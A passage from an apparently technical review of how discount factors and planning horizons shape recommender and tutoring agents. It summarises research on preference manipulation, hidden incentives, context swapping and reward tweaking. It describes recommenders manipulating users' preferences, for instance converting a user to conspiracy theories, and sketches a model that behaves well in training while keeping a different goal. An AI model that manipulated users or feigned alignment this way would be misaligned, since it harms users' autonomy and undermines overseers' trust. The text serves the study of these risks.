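| 0.5 | pays | doesn't pay | doesn't pay |
| 0.75 | pays | doesn't pay | pays |
| 0.87 | doesn't pay | doesn't pay | pays |
| 0.95 | doesn't pay | pays | pays |

With g = 5, both kinds of influence increase the agent's return at gamma = 0.75, so an intermediate gamma would be worse than either extreme. The safe range disappears at g = 2, where both thresholds are 0.833. More generally, a safe range exists only if clickbait's immediate gain divided by its later loss per step, here 5, is smaller than c/g.

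These figures describe one user, but a service usually applies the same discount factor to everyone. To be safe for all users, the factor must be high enough for the user who reacts least to being fooled and low enough for the user whose preferences are easiest to change. With millions of users, there may well be no value that meets both conditions.

Limiting planning depth again gives a different result from discounting. An undiscounted agent that re-plans with a depth of two would use neither influence even at g = 5, provided that clickbait fools each user only once. It would postpone the clickbait forever, and it would avoid the preference change because that would lose 10 points and gain back only 5 within the planning window. So even when no gamma is safe, another kind of horizon may be. Choosing one would still require estimates of how many points each influence would lose and gain.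 Carroll and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term influence at all.

### Users who look ahead too

In all these models the user only reacts to the algorithm, but real users sometimes try to influence it, for instance by skipping a song they like because they don't want ten more of the same kind. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead users have to look for this to be worthwhile.

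In the model, each user has a deliberate "system 2", which decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive "system 1", which determines how long the engagement lasts. The model generalises one by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which the user has the same chance of stopping at every moment of an engagement. The platform maximises engagement time, discounted by its own gamma. It bases its initial estimate of what a particular user wants on the mix of users in the population, and updates that estimate whenever the user accepts or refuses an item. Users commit to a rule for how often they accept each kind of item, and the platform then chooses the response that is best for itself. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the users as leaders and the platform as follower.

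One of Shirali's examples is a music service. A woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Suppose she gets 10 points from each calm recommendation she accepts and 8 from each of the singer's. The platform prefers to play the singer, and many other listeners do want the singer most.

If enough users share her aims, they can steer the platform together. By refusing the singer often enough, they make calm music the better opening choice, and none of them has to sit through the singer first. If they are too rare for that, she has to reveal herself. Refusing the singer once gives up 8 points and brings calm music from the next step on, which is worth 2 points more per step. This is the same calculation as the agent's in the previous section, with c = 8 and g = 2, so her own effective horizon must exceed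 1 + 8/2 = 5 steps. In Shirali's notation, where r(a) is the reward from the tempting item and r(b) the reward from the one she would rather have, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{user}}} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

If her horizon is shorter than this, she accepts the singer every time, which also serves the platform's goal. Over 100 steps she collects 800 points, while a listener with a longer horizon who refused once would collect 990. The closer the two rewards are, the longer the horizon she needs. If calm music were worth only 8.5 points, she would need a horizon of more than 17 steps, although she would also lose fewer points per step by accepting the singer.

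A button for showing disinterest can reduce this burden, even though pressing it takes effort. Suppose that she loses 1 point by pressing it, and that the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does. She can now press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time. The singer then brings the platform no more listening time than calm music would, so the platform has no reason to keep offering the singer. Her first step now earns her about 4 − 1 = 3 points instead of 0. Steering therefore loses her 5 points instead of 8, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The advantage shrinks as the button takes more effort to press, and it disappears when pressing it loses her 4 points.

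The platform's own horizon has a more limited effect. When other users pull the recommendations towards the tempting item, a more far-sighted platform responds to milder refusals. This helps users who are numerous enough to steer it, because they needn't refuse so often. But the platform's discount factor doesn't appear in the threshold for the rare user, so without the button, the woman in the example needs a horizon of more than five steps whatever the platform's horizon.

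Shirali's results are mathematical and assume more knowledge than people or platforms have. In the model, users know exactly how rewarding each item is to them, and the platform knows the rules by which they choose. Users' interests also stay fixed for the whole session, which excludes changes of preference like Bob's. However, the model shows why a far-sighted platform may harm users without losing engagement. Users who are too short-sighted to refuse tempting items keep accepting them, so a platform with a longer horizon still has no lost engagement to take into account.

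## Theory: what a short horizon costs

The listener in Shirali's example benefits from giving up some reward now for a little more at every later step. An agent can also help people gradually, and a short horizon removes its reason to do so.

A hypothetical tutoring program is rewarded for its pupil's enjoyment. Easy games earn 10 points per step. A dull exercise earns 0 points, but what the pupil learns from it makes every later step worth 11. Choosing the exercise therefore loses 10 points now and gains 1 point per step afterwards. These are the figures used earlier for a permanent change in a user's preferences, so the threshold is also the same, gamma = 0.909.

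With gamma = 0.9, the program calculates a value of 100 points for a future of games and 99 for the exercise and everything after it, so it never sets the exercise. Suppose the pupil's parents judge the results at gamma = 0.99. The games are then worth 1,000 points and the exercise 1,089, so the program's short horizon has lost the pupil 1,089 − 1,000 = 89 points.

Setting gamma to 0.9 does not reliably prevent manipulation, so the designer has less reason to accept the loss of the exercise. Converting Bob to conspiracy theories increases the agent's discounted return at any gamma above 0.55, so the agent would still do it at 0.9. With gamma at 0.55, the agent would leave Bob alone, but it would also reject any lesson that loses 10 points now unless it gained more than 8.2 points at every later step.

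### The same numbers with a different story

The fitness app described by Carroll and colleagues shows the problem more clearly. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and the app can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with a nudge in place of conspiracy material. When tired, she objects to the nudge, but it energises her. Once energised, she wants the app to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then.

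The horizon therefore has the same effect as in Bob's case, and the app nudges Diana when she is tired only if it counts rewards over at least three steps. A myopic app would maintain her exercise habit once she had it, but would never restart it after a lapse.

Carroll and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the preferences of the original Bob and the energised Diana should count. Under that assumption, a system that might serve either of them, and can use only the numbers, can't get both cases right. The paper calls Bob's conversion undesirable but Diana's nudge hard to assess, because overriding a tired person's refusal may be paternalistic.

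One objection is that the model should include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues answer that designers would have to elicit this information from people, and that current methods for learning rewards mix moods and biases with considered preferences. They expect that two situations with the same structure could easily produce similar numbers in practice. Their answer is more convincing for a social media feed, which can influence people in many ways, than for a fitness app, whose designer at least knows what the nudges are for.

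Whether a short horizon rules out an influence depends on how the influence's initial loss of reward compares with its later gain. If manipulation usually took longer than help to make up its initial loss, some intermediate horizon would exclude much of the manipulation and keep most of the help. The theory doesn't imply that manipulation is slower, and teaching seems to be among the slower kinds of influence.

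### How large the loss can be

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a general limit on the loss. They distinguish the discount factor that measures success, γ_eval, from a smaller one, γ, that the agent uses to choose its policy. If the agent knows exactly how its actions affect the world and every reward lies between 0 and R_max, then

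$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)R_{\max}$$

The right-hand form is the difference between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest possible reward. For discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, it is (100 − 10) R_max = 90 R_max. No policy can earn more than 100 R_max in total, so the bound guarantees very little.

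Because rewards are never negative, the smaller gamma can only make a policy look worse than it is, and by at most the amount in the formula. An agent may undervalue the best policy by that full amount and so choose another. The policy it chooses is worth at least as much as the agent estimates, so the loss can't exceed that amount.

In the tutor's case the limit is 90 × 11 = 990 points, about 11 times the actual loss of 89. The program undervalues the exercise by the full 990 points, but it also undervalues the games by 900, which the formula leaves out.

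| gamma used to choose | effective horizon (steps) | limit on the loss (points) | tutor's actual loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,089 | 89 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 990 | 89 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 880 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 550 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on the loss falls gradually as gamma rises, but the actual loss disappears once gamma passes 0.909. A modest increase in gamma therefore recovers the whole loss if it crosses that threshold, and none of it otherwise.

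The formula's limit is much closer to the actual loss when the tempting option earns nothing after it ends. Suppose an app can either entertain a user for seven days at 1 point a day, after which the user leaves for good, or spend seven days on a set-up that earns nothing and then earn 1 point a day forever. At gamma = 0.9, the entertainment is worth 5.2 points and the set-up 4.8, so the app entertains. At gamma = 0.99, the values are 6.8 and 93.2. Judged at gamma = 0.99, the app's choice loses 86.4 points, close to the formula's limit of 90.

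Which of these cases is typical depends on the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features that limit the loss from shallow planning when the agent's model is accurate. Some of these features depend only on the rewards, and others on how actions change the state. For example, looking further ahead would add little if the effects of every action wore off within a few steps, but it could add more if the effects lasted, as when a pupil learns a skill and keeps it for life.

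The evaluation gamma of 0.99 is also a choice. Someone who cares equally about all later steps would use the undiscounted total, and Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how far a discounting agent can fall short of maximising it. Their example is an abstract loop, which can be pictured as a help desk dealing with a fault. Opening the case loses 1 point. The help desk can then patch the fault, which earns 0.9 points but lets the fault return, or repair it for good, which loses another point. At gamma = 0.9, patching for ever is worth −1 and repairing is worth −1.9, so the help desk patches. Without discounting, repairing loses 2 points in total, while patching loses 0.1 points per round and so loses more after 20 rounds.

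Yin and colleagues conclude that raising gamma may fail to close such a gap, no matter how near gamma is to 1. Their example supports this only because they set the amount the patch earns back equal to gamma, so raising gamma also changes the problem. If that amount is fixed at 0.9, an agent with gamma = 0.99 chooses the repair.

These are all losses of reward, which may not be losses to the user. Evaluated at gamma = 0.99, converting Bob earns 9,800 points and leaving him alone earns 1,000. An agent that plans at gamma = 0.5 leaves him alone, so the loss by the formula's measure is 8,800 points. The loss is the same when the app leaves Diana on her couch.

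### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent that has estimated the effects of its actions from limited data may do better with a shorter horizon, even when judged on long-run reward. This is the main result of Jiang and colleagues, who explain it as a form of overfitting. At gamma = 0, the same policy is best whatever the agent believes about later consequences (unless two actions tie). As gamma rises, more policies could be best under some such belief. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and at a high enough gamma at least 256 of them could be best. An error in the data can more easily make a poor policy look best when there are more such policies.

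Their limit on the loss therefore has a second term, which they add to the first:

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at the agent's gamma, and δ is the probability that the limit does not hold. As the agent's gamma approaches the evaluation gamma, the first term shrinks and the second grows, so an intermediate gamma usually gives the lowest limit. More data shrinks the second term and raises that gamma.

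The second term exaggerates the absolute danger, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. With ten states, two actions and δ = 5%, an agent planning at gamma = 0.99 would need more than 100,000 observations of every action in every state before the term fell below the largest total reward the agent could earn. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, find the same weakness in related bounds on the effect of model error, which become uninformative at large discount factors.

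Jiang and colleagues tested how the best gamma for planning changes with the amount of data, using 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. The agents estimated a model of each problem from between 5 and 50 records of ten random steps, and their plans were scored at gamma = 0.99. On average, the best gamma for planning stayed below 0.65 and rose as the data increased. In a second test, an agent planned by sampling possible futures in a problem too large to solve exactly. An intermediate planning depth worked best at each of three sample sizes, and the best depth grew with the number of samples.

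Newer systems that learn a model of their environment show a similar pattern. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning depth on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's normal depth of six. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the depth separately for each state, so the agent plans fewer steps ahead where its model has larger errors.

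None of these experiments involved users, so applying them to a recommender or a tutor is an inference, though a reasonable one because a user's preference state is hidden and its slow changes are hard to measure. For example, an exercise might lose 10 points and teach nothing. A tutor planning at gamma = 0.9 would set it only if it overestimated the later gain by more than 1.11 points per step, while at gamma = 0.99 an error of just over 0.1 is enough. Similarly, a far-sighted agent with a poor model of its users may try to manipulate them in ways that benefit nobody, including itself.

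Poor modelling doesn't always favour a short horizon, though. If the tutor can't tell which pupils will benefit, it can still set the exercise for everyone. Judged at gamma = 0.99, each success gains 89 points and each failure loses 10, so this beats setting no exercises if more than about one pupil in ten benefits. If failing also makes a pupil enjoy every later step 1 point less, each failure loses 109 points, and more than 55% of pupils must benefit.

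A short horizon that performs best at first may not do so as data accumulates. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing gamma by cross-validation, which means learning a model from part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed gamma at every amount of data. A service that followed this advice would tend to raise gamma as it collected more data on its users. Because cross-validation measures only reward, the service could pass the threshold for changing users' preferences without anyone having decided that it should.

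### Whether to accept the loss

Krueger and colleagues' paper and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* advise keeping systems myopic, which means accepting the loss. The best argument for doing so is that a short horizon puts some influences out of the agent's reach, so nobody has to detect them or agree on whether they count as manipulation. The designer also avoids relying on a reward signal that goes up when manipulation succeeds. And the loss can be easier to make up for than a change in preferences is to reverse. A pupil who misses an exercise can get it from a teacher, while a user whose preferences have changed may no longer want them changed back. If the agent models its users badly, a shorter horizon may lose nothing.

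Carroll, the first author of *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, and his colleagues are more sceptical of short horizons in the 2024 paper. They object that a myopic system may perform unacceptably badly and can still influence people in ways that bring immediate reward, as clickbait does. They also point out that influence is sometimes the main reason to build a system, as with educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A short horizon would make these systems worse at what people use them for. Companies have another reason to reject short horizons, since some have measured gains from longer ones in their own products.

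As an alternative, Carroll and colleagues propose allowing an influence only if every version of the person would rate its outcome at least as highly as the outcome of doing nothing. In one of their examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. But the rule forbids nudging Diana, because her tired self objects, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many situations it would permit only inaction. It could also forbid the tutor's exercise if the pupil, before learning anything, would rather keep playing. Approval-based training instead keeps the horizon short and has an overseer score each action by its expected long-run value, so a myopic tutor could earn its reward on the day it sets the exercise.

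## Tests of whether short-horizon training produces a short-sighted agent

Accepting the loss from a short horizon makes sense only if an agent trained that way ignores the later effects of its actions. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this on very small problems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Simple learning algorithms mostly behaved as their horizon would suggest. But adding a common tuning method or switching to a different algorithm sometimes produced agents that gave up reward now to get more later, even with gamma at 0.

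The paper first considers a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues call the second route an auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that the algorithm changes the data it later receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so changes the warning system's future data.

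### How training can hide an incentive

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed by training, and being pursued by the learner. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase the learner's performance. Training reveals the incentive if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain. Otherwise the incentive stays hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

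If some types of user are harder to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable users away. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive because it ignores how today's recommendations affect who uses the system next week. A procedure that compares several recommenders after a month might reveal it. Even then, a recommender might not act on the incentive, perhaps because working out which articles drive those users away is too difficult.

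Evidence from complicated systems is hard to interpret. If a large recommender does not manipulate its users, training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or the recommender may not have learned to do it yet. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

Hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour it would encourage. Users may still change their minds after reading a good article, and the recommender has no reason to prevent that. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences as they are.

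### Two unit tests

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, without any information about them. Both have a mean of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, and otherwise has a variance of σ².

A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 at the current step and lowers it by σ² at the next. It therefore reduces the total expected error over two or more steps if σ² is greater than 0.25, but never over one step. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

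The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the step before:

| previous action | reward for defecting now | reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. By the same calculation as for influence, cooperating increases the discounted return when gamma is above 0.5. With gamma at 0, the agent should defect, and it passes the test if it does. Despite its name, "cooperation" is the unwanted behaviour here, in which the agent gives up reward now to improve the situation it will face later. The agent can't see its own previous action, and this affects the results.

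Krueger and colleagues first ran both tests with plain learning algorithms. For the predictions, they used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the learner's parameters to reduce the current error. For the dilemma, they used REINFORCE with the discount factor gamma set to 0. REINFORCE makes an action more likely when high reward follows it. These learners almost always passed.

### Selection between learners

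The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a method for finding good settings for a learning algorithm. It runs many learners side by side. Every T steps, it scores them, overwrites the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It copies what a learner has learned as well as its settings, so it can select directly for a behaviour.

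In these tests the score was the learner's performance at the last step of the interval. That looks myopic, but in the dilemma it rewards foresight. If a learner cooperates with probability p at every step, its expected reward at any step after the first is

$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated at the previous step, and the second is the loss from cooperating now. The total rises with p, from −1/2 for a learner that always defects to 0 for one that always cooperates. REINFORCE at gamma = 0 credits an action only with its immediate reward, so it favours defecting. Selection compares whole learners, whose scores include the effects of their earlier actions.

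Learners in large populations often failed both tests. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma, and cooperation took hold only with large enough populations and short intervals. Short intervals give selection more chances to act. A large population is more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, whose copies can then spread.

Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step, when selection's horizon is no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then depends on a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step. In their example, five learners all cooperate until one defects, earns 1/2 and is copied over a second learner. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2 and its copy earns 1/2, so the copy overwrites the original and defection doesn't spread.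 By the rewards in the table, both defectors would earn −1/2 at the following step, and the remaining cooperators, at 0, would start to replace them.

To separate this correlation from a longer horizon, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE layer, which adjusted the learners to maximise their summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Summing reward over several steps is therefore enough to restore the longer horizon, even with the inner algorithm's gamma still at 0.

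### Q-learning at gamma = 0

Correlation alone can also cause a failure, without any selection between learners. Q-learning estimates a value for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With gamma at 0, the estimate is the action's average immediate reward. The agent in this test took a random action one time in ten.

If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, it would value defecting at 0 and cooperating at −1/2, and would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so most of its defections follow a defection and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. If it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 each time, until it values cooperating more highly again.

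In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed close to −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect, and its estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Most runs lasted 3,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues extended some to 50,000 steps and found that cooperation persisted, though they haven't proved that it would last indefinitely.

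To produce these failures, the researchers had to give the agent one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and start it as though it had just cooperated. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that Q-learning can fail at gamma = 0, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail in ordinary use.

In the failing runs, the agent credited its current action with reward that its previous action had earned, because it couldn't observe which situation it was in. It wasn't planning ahead. If it had observed its previous action, it could have kept separate estimates for the two situations and learned to defect in both. A recommender can't observe its users' preference state either, so it might make a similar mistake, although it usually has a detailed record of what it has shown them.

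*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports related behaviour in two Q-learners that play against each other. Each player has two dollars and decides whether to put them into a shared pool, which grows by a factor between 1 and 2 before the players split it equally. Each would do better by keeping the money, whatever the other does. In 100 simulations for each of several growth factors, the players learned to keep their money only when the factor was low. At high factors they cooperated imperfectly, in cycles, even though they had no memory of past play and so couldn't punish each other for defecting.

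Such cooperation may be temporary. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024, revised August 2026) prove that it eventually breaks down in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma if the players keep trying other actions. In their simulations, the time to breakdown grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. They also cite simulation studies in which collusion didn't survive at low discount factors, which fits with the special start that Krueger and colleagues needed at gamma = 0. But these games differ from a game against one's past self because a second player is learning at the same time.

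### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit.

This reverses the effect of selection in the dilemma. A single defector among cooperators always arrives just after another agent has cooperated. It therefore earns 1/2 at every step while most of the others earn 0, so selection now copies the defector.

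Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of the plain algorithms. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning because the agent's last action no longer determined its situation, and no run ended up mostly cooperating.

For a video service, the equivalent would be to rotate users among separately trained recommenders, so that a recommender that changes someone's tastes isn't rewarded for that person's later clicks. This assumes that what happens to one group of users doesn't affect the others, and that the groups are similar enough for any one recommender to serve them all.

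### A simulated news site

The second assumption failed when Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping on a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click, with no reward for later steps.

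In the simulation, showing a type of user a type of article makes those users slightly more interested in it. It also changes how often they come back, in proportion to how much the top article interests them. The recommender will therefore change its users whatever it does, and the experiment tests whether selection between recommenders increases this change.

The researchers trained 20 recommenders with and without selection, in 20 pairs of trials with matching random starts. Every ten steps, selection replaced the less accurate recommenders with copies of the more accurate ones. This made predictions more accurate and training faster, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up the change in who used the site. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

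Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy, because more accurate ones might change their users more just by showing people what they like. Recommenders trained with selection had changed both the audience and its interests more than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong predictors respond to the incentive. An audience of one type is easier to predict, so accuracy is partly a result of the change, which makes the comparison imperfect.

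The pattern held as long as the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Real audiences might not meet either condition, and Krueger and colleagues call the simulation extremely crude.

When combined with selection, context swapping had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far users changed. Without selection, it mainly made learning worse. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this problem, because the audiences in the different copies drift apart and a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. Real groups of users differ from the outset, so the same difficulty would probably arise sooner with them.

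### Retraining on a long-term metric

A company can lengthen a recommender's horizon without running a population of learners. Carroll and colleagues argue that it does so whenever it picks items by their predicted effect on a long-term metric and regularly retrains the predictor. A long-term metric, such as total watch time in a session, sums up later behaviour. Each choice looks myopic because the recommender shows the item with the highest prediction.

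The argument describes a loop with four steps:

1. The company deploys a recommender that shows whichever item has the highest predicted metric.
2. It records what the recommender showed and how the metric turned out.
3. It trains the predictor further on these records.
4. It deploys the updated recommender and starts again.

This loop has the same form as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Policy iteration estimates how much reward follows each action under the current policy, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats. If the estimates are accurate enough, it reaches the policy that is best for the long-term metric.

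Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories shows how this can happen. Suppose a session has three steps and the metric is the total of Bob's scores from the current step to the end of the session. The first recommender leaves everyone alone, except for a rare random experiment with conspiracy material. If an experiment converts Bob at the first step, the recommender loses 100 points. It then leaves him alone, losing another 100 at the second step and gaining 10 at the third, once he has recovered. The first predictor therefore assigns a value of −190 to converting him and 30 to leaving him alone.

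The predictor also learns that users who already believe in conspiracies respond well to more conspiracy material. The second recommender therefore shows it to converted users, but still doesn't show it to the original Bob. When a rare experiment converts a user, the recommender now loses 100 points and then earns 100 twice.

| recommender that produced the data | predicted total for converting Bob | predicted total for leaving him alone |
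|---|---|---|
| leaves everyone alone | −190 | 30 |
| shows conspiracies only to converted users | 100 | 30 |

The third recommender converts Bob at the start of each session, even though it still only picks the item with the highest prediction and nobody has set a discount factor. If the metric had been Bob's score for the current step alone, the predictions would have stayed at −100 and 10 in every round, and retraining would not have led the recommender to convert him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system's effective horizon is best thought of as the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises.

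They attach several caveats. Long-term metrics are hard to predict accurately, for example because old data can distort the predictions. If the predictor in Bob's case weighted every round equally, its estimate for conversion would be −45 after two rounds and would take five rounds to rise above 30. Users also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, so the problem may shift before the loop settles. Real services also filter and reorder recommendations, often to add variety, and a filter that removed conspiracy material would keep the loop from learning to convert Bob.

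Carroll and colleagues write that nobody has yet studied how much these complications limit a real system's ability to influence people. Their argument is mathematical, and they report no experiment. The algebra is standard, but it is unclear how closely commercial retraining resembles the loop.

### Putting the future into the reward

A designer can also make a short-horizon agent act far-sightedly by changing its reward. Tessler and Mannor's *Reward Tweaking* does this to help agents that train badly at high values of gamma. It replaces the original reward with one chosen so that an agent with a low gamma behaves as if it were maximising the undiscounted total of the original.

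For a task of fixed length and any gamma above 0, a simple replacement is to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ, counting from 0, which cancels the discount exactly. At gamma = 0.5, the rewards in a three-step interaction are multiplied by 1, 2 and 4. An agent with this gamma would normally leave Bob alone, because converting him gives the higher return only when gamma is above 0.55. With the multiplied rewards, converting him is worth 100 points and leaving him alone is worth 30, the same as without discounting.

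This method fails at gamma = 0, because the agent then ignores every reward after the first, however large. Two courses of action that start the same way and end differently must get the same score. But the new reward can still make the best first step look best. One of Tessler and Mannor's constructions adds the value of the future to the present reward:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_{t+1}]$$

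Here V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect from the next step onwards. At gamma = 0, all of this total becomes part of the current step's reward.

They illustrate this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a wall. The agent loses 1 point per step, but only half a point for each step in a puddle along the way. With gamma below about 0.7, an agent given the original reward stays in the puddle and ends with −11 points, while the best route gives −6.5. With the new reward, even a myopic agent finds the best route. The researchers calculated this reward from the solution to the problem, so the agent didn't need to look ahead itself.

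In a harder test, the agent had to learn to control a simulated one-legged robot while a second program learned the new reward. This program compared stretches of the agent's past behaviour, up to 100 steps long, and adjusted the reward so that its discounted sums ranked them in the same order as their original totals. The scores below are averages over five runs, measured by the original, undiscounted reward:

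| gamma | effective horizon (steps) | original reward | learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |

At gamma = 0.97, the learned reward more than tripled the average score, though results varied widely between runs. At gamma = 0.9, it recovered only a small part of the score lost to the short horizon. Learning a far-sighted reward is evidently harder than calculating one for a small grid.

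Neither task involves people, but the mathematics applies to any reward. A low gamma shortens an agent's optimisation horizon only if each step's reward measures that step alone. If today's reward is a prediction of whether the user will still subscribe next year, even an agent with a gamma of 0 has an incentive to affect next year's subscriptions. Finding a system's horizon therefore requires knowing gamma, how the designers calculate the reward, and how they select between versions of the system.

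### Arguments about models that acquire longer aims

The essay *Non-myopia stories* collects six ways in which an AI model might come to pursue aims that extend beyond its training episodes. It calls a model myopic if the model cares only about the current episode. An episode may last many steps, so this definition is looser than a one-step horizon. Most of the six are untested arguments.

Selection between learners has the most support, and the essay cites Krueger and colleagues as evidence. It adds that engineers do something similar by hand when they try several training set-ups and keep the best. A team that kept whichever recommender had the highest engagement after a month would be selecting on a month's behaviour, regardless of each recommender's gamma. The essay leaves open whether engineers make enough of these choices to have much effect.

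Human judgement may also lead a model trained on short episodes to act on long-term consequences. Suppose a person rates each new feature that a model writes by guessing how many users it will attract. The model may learn to make the same forecast and choose features accordingly. This is close to reward tweaking, with a person's forecast in place of a calculated value. The same could happen under the approval-based training described earlier.

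The other four routes are more speculative. A language model might imitate people who have long-term goals. Training might favour goals without a deadline because they are simpler. A model might cooperate with later copies of itself because it expects them to reason as it does, although the essay notes that training would normally select against this if it lowered immediate reward. A model whose goal differs from the intended one might score better in training if it cared about the future, because it would then have a reason to behave well until training could no longer change it.

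A reader commenting on the essay objects that this kind of training may produce a model that repeats whatever earned reward in the past, including far-sighted behaviour, without pursuing a goal or working out the consequences. The Q-learning agents that cooperated at gamma = 0 behaved this way.

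## Experiments with simulated users of recommender systems

Researchers who simulate a recommender's users can see each user's preferences at every step and rerun the same user with a different recommender. A company that wants to know whether its recommender has changed real users' preferences can observe only their clicks. However, researchers must also write the rule by which the simulated users change, and the results depend heavily on that rule.

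### Users who adopt convenient preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained short- and long-horizon recommenders on simulated users. They represented both preferences and content as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the user's preference and the item, so a perfect match scores 1 and an opposite scores −1. At each step the recommender shows a feed with a mix of content types, and the user picks one item from it.

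The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to like. Simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to serve well. When they consider a new preference, they give a weight of 0.9 to engagement as judged by their present preferences and 0.1 to engagement as judged by the new one. Carroll and colleagues added the assumption that users expect future feeds to exaggerate the current one. If one type of content has twice the share of another today, users expect it to have eight times the share in future. A recommender can therefore shift users' preferences by filling the feed with one kind of content.

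The recommender gains from moving them because users with some preferences choose less randomly than others. The probability that a user with preferences u picks item x is

$$P(x) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u}$$

where s(x) is the item's share of the feed and β is higher for users who stick more closely to their preferences. Users start near 130° on the circle. The researchers gave β a peak of 4 at 270° and a lower peak of 1 at 80°. By this formula, a user at 270° who sees an even mix of all content averages about 0.86 points per choice, and a user at 80° about 0.45. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the environment so that a far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences.

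### Two horizons and a penalty

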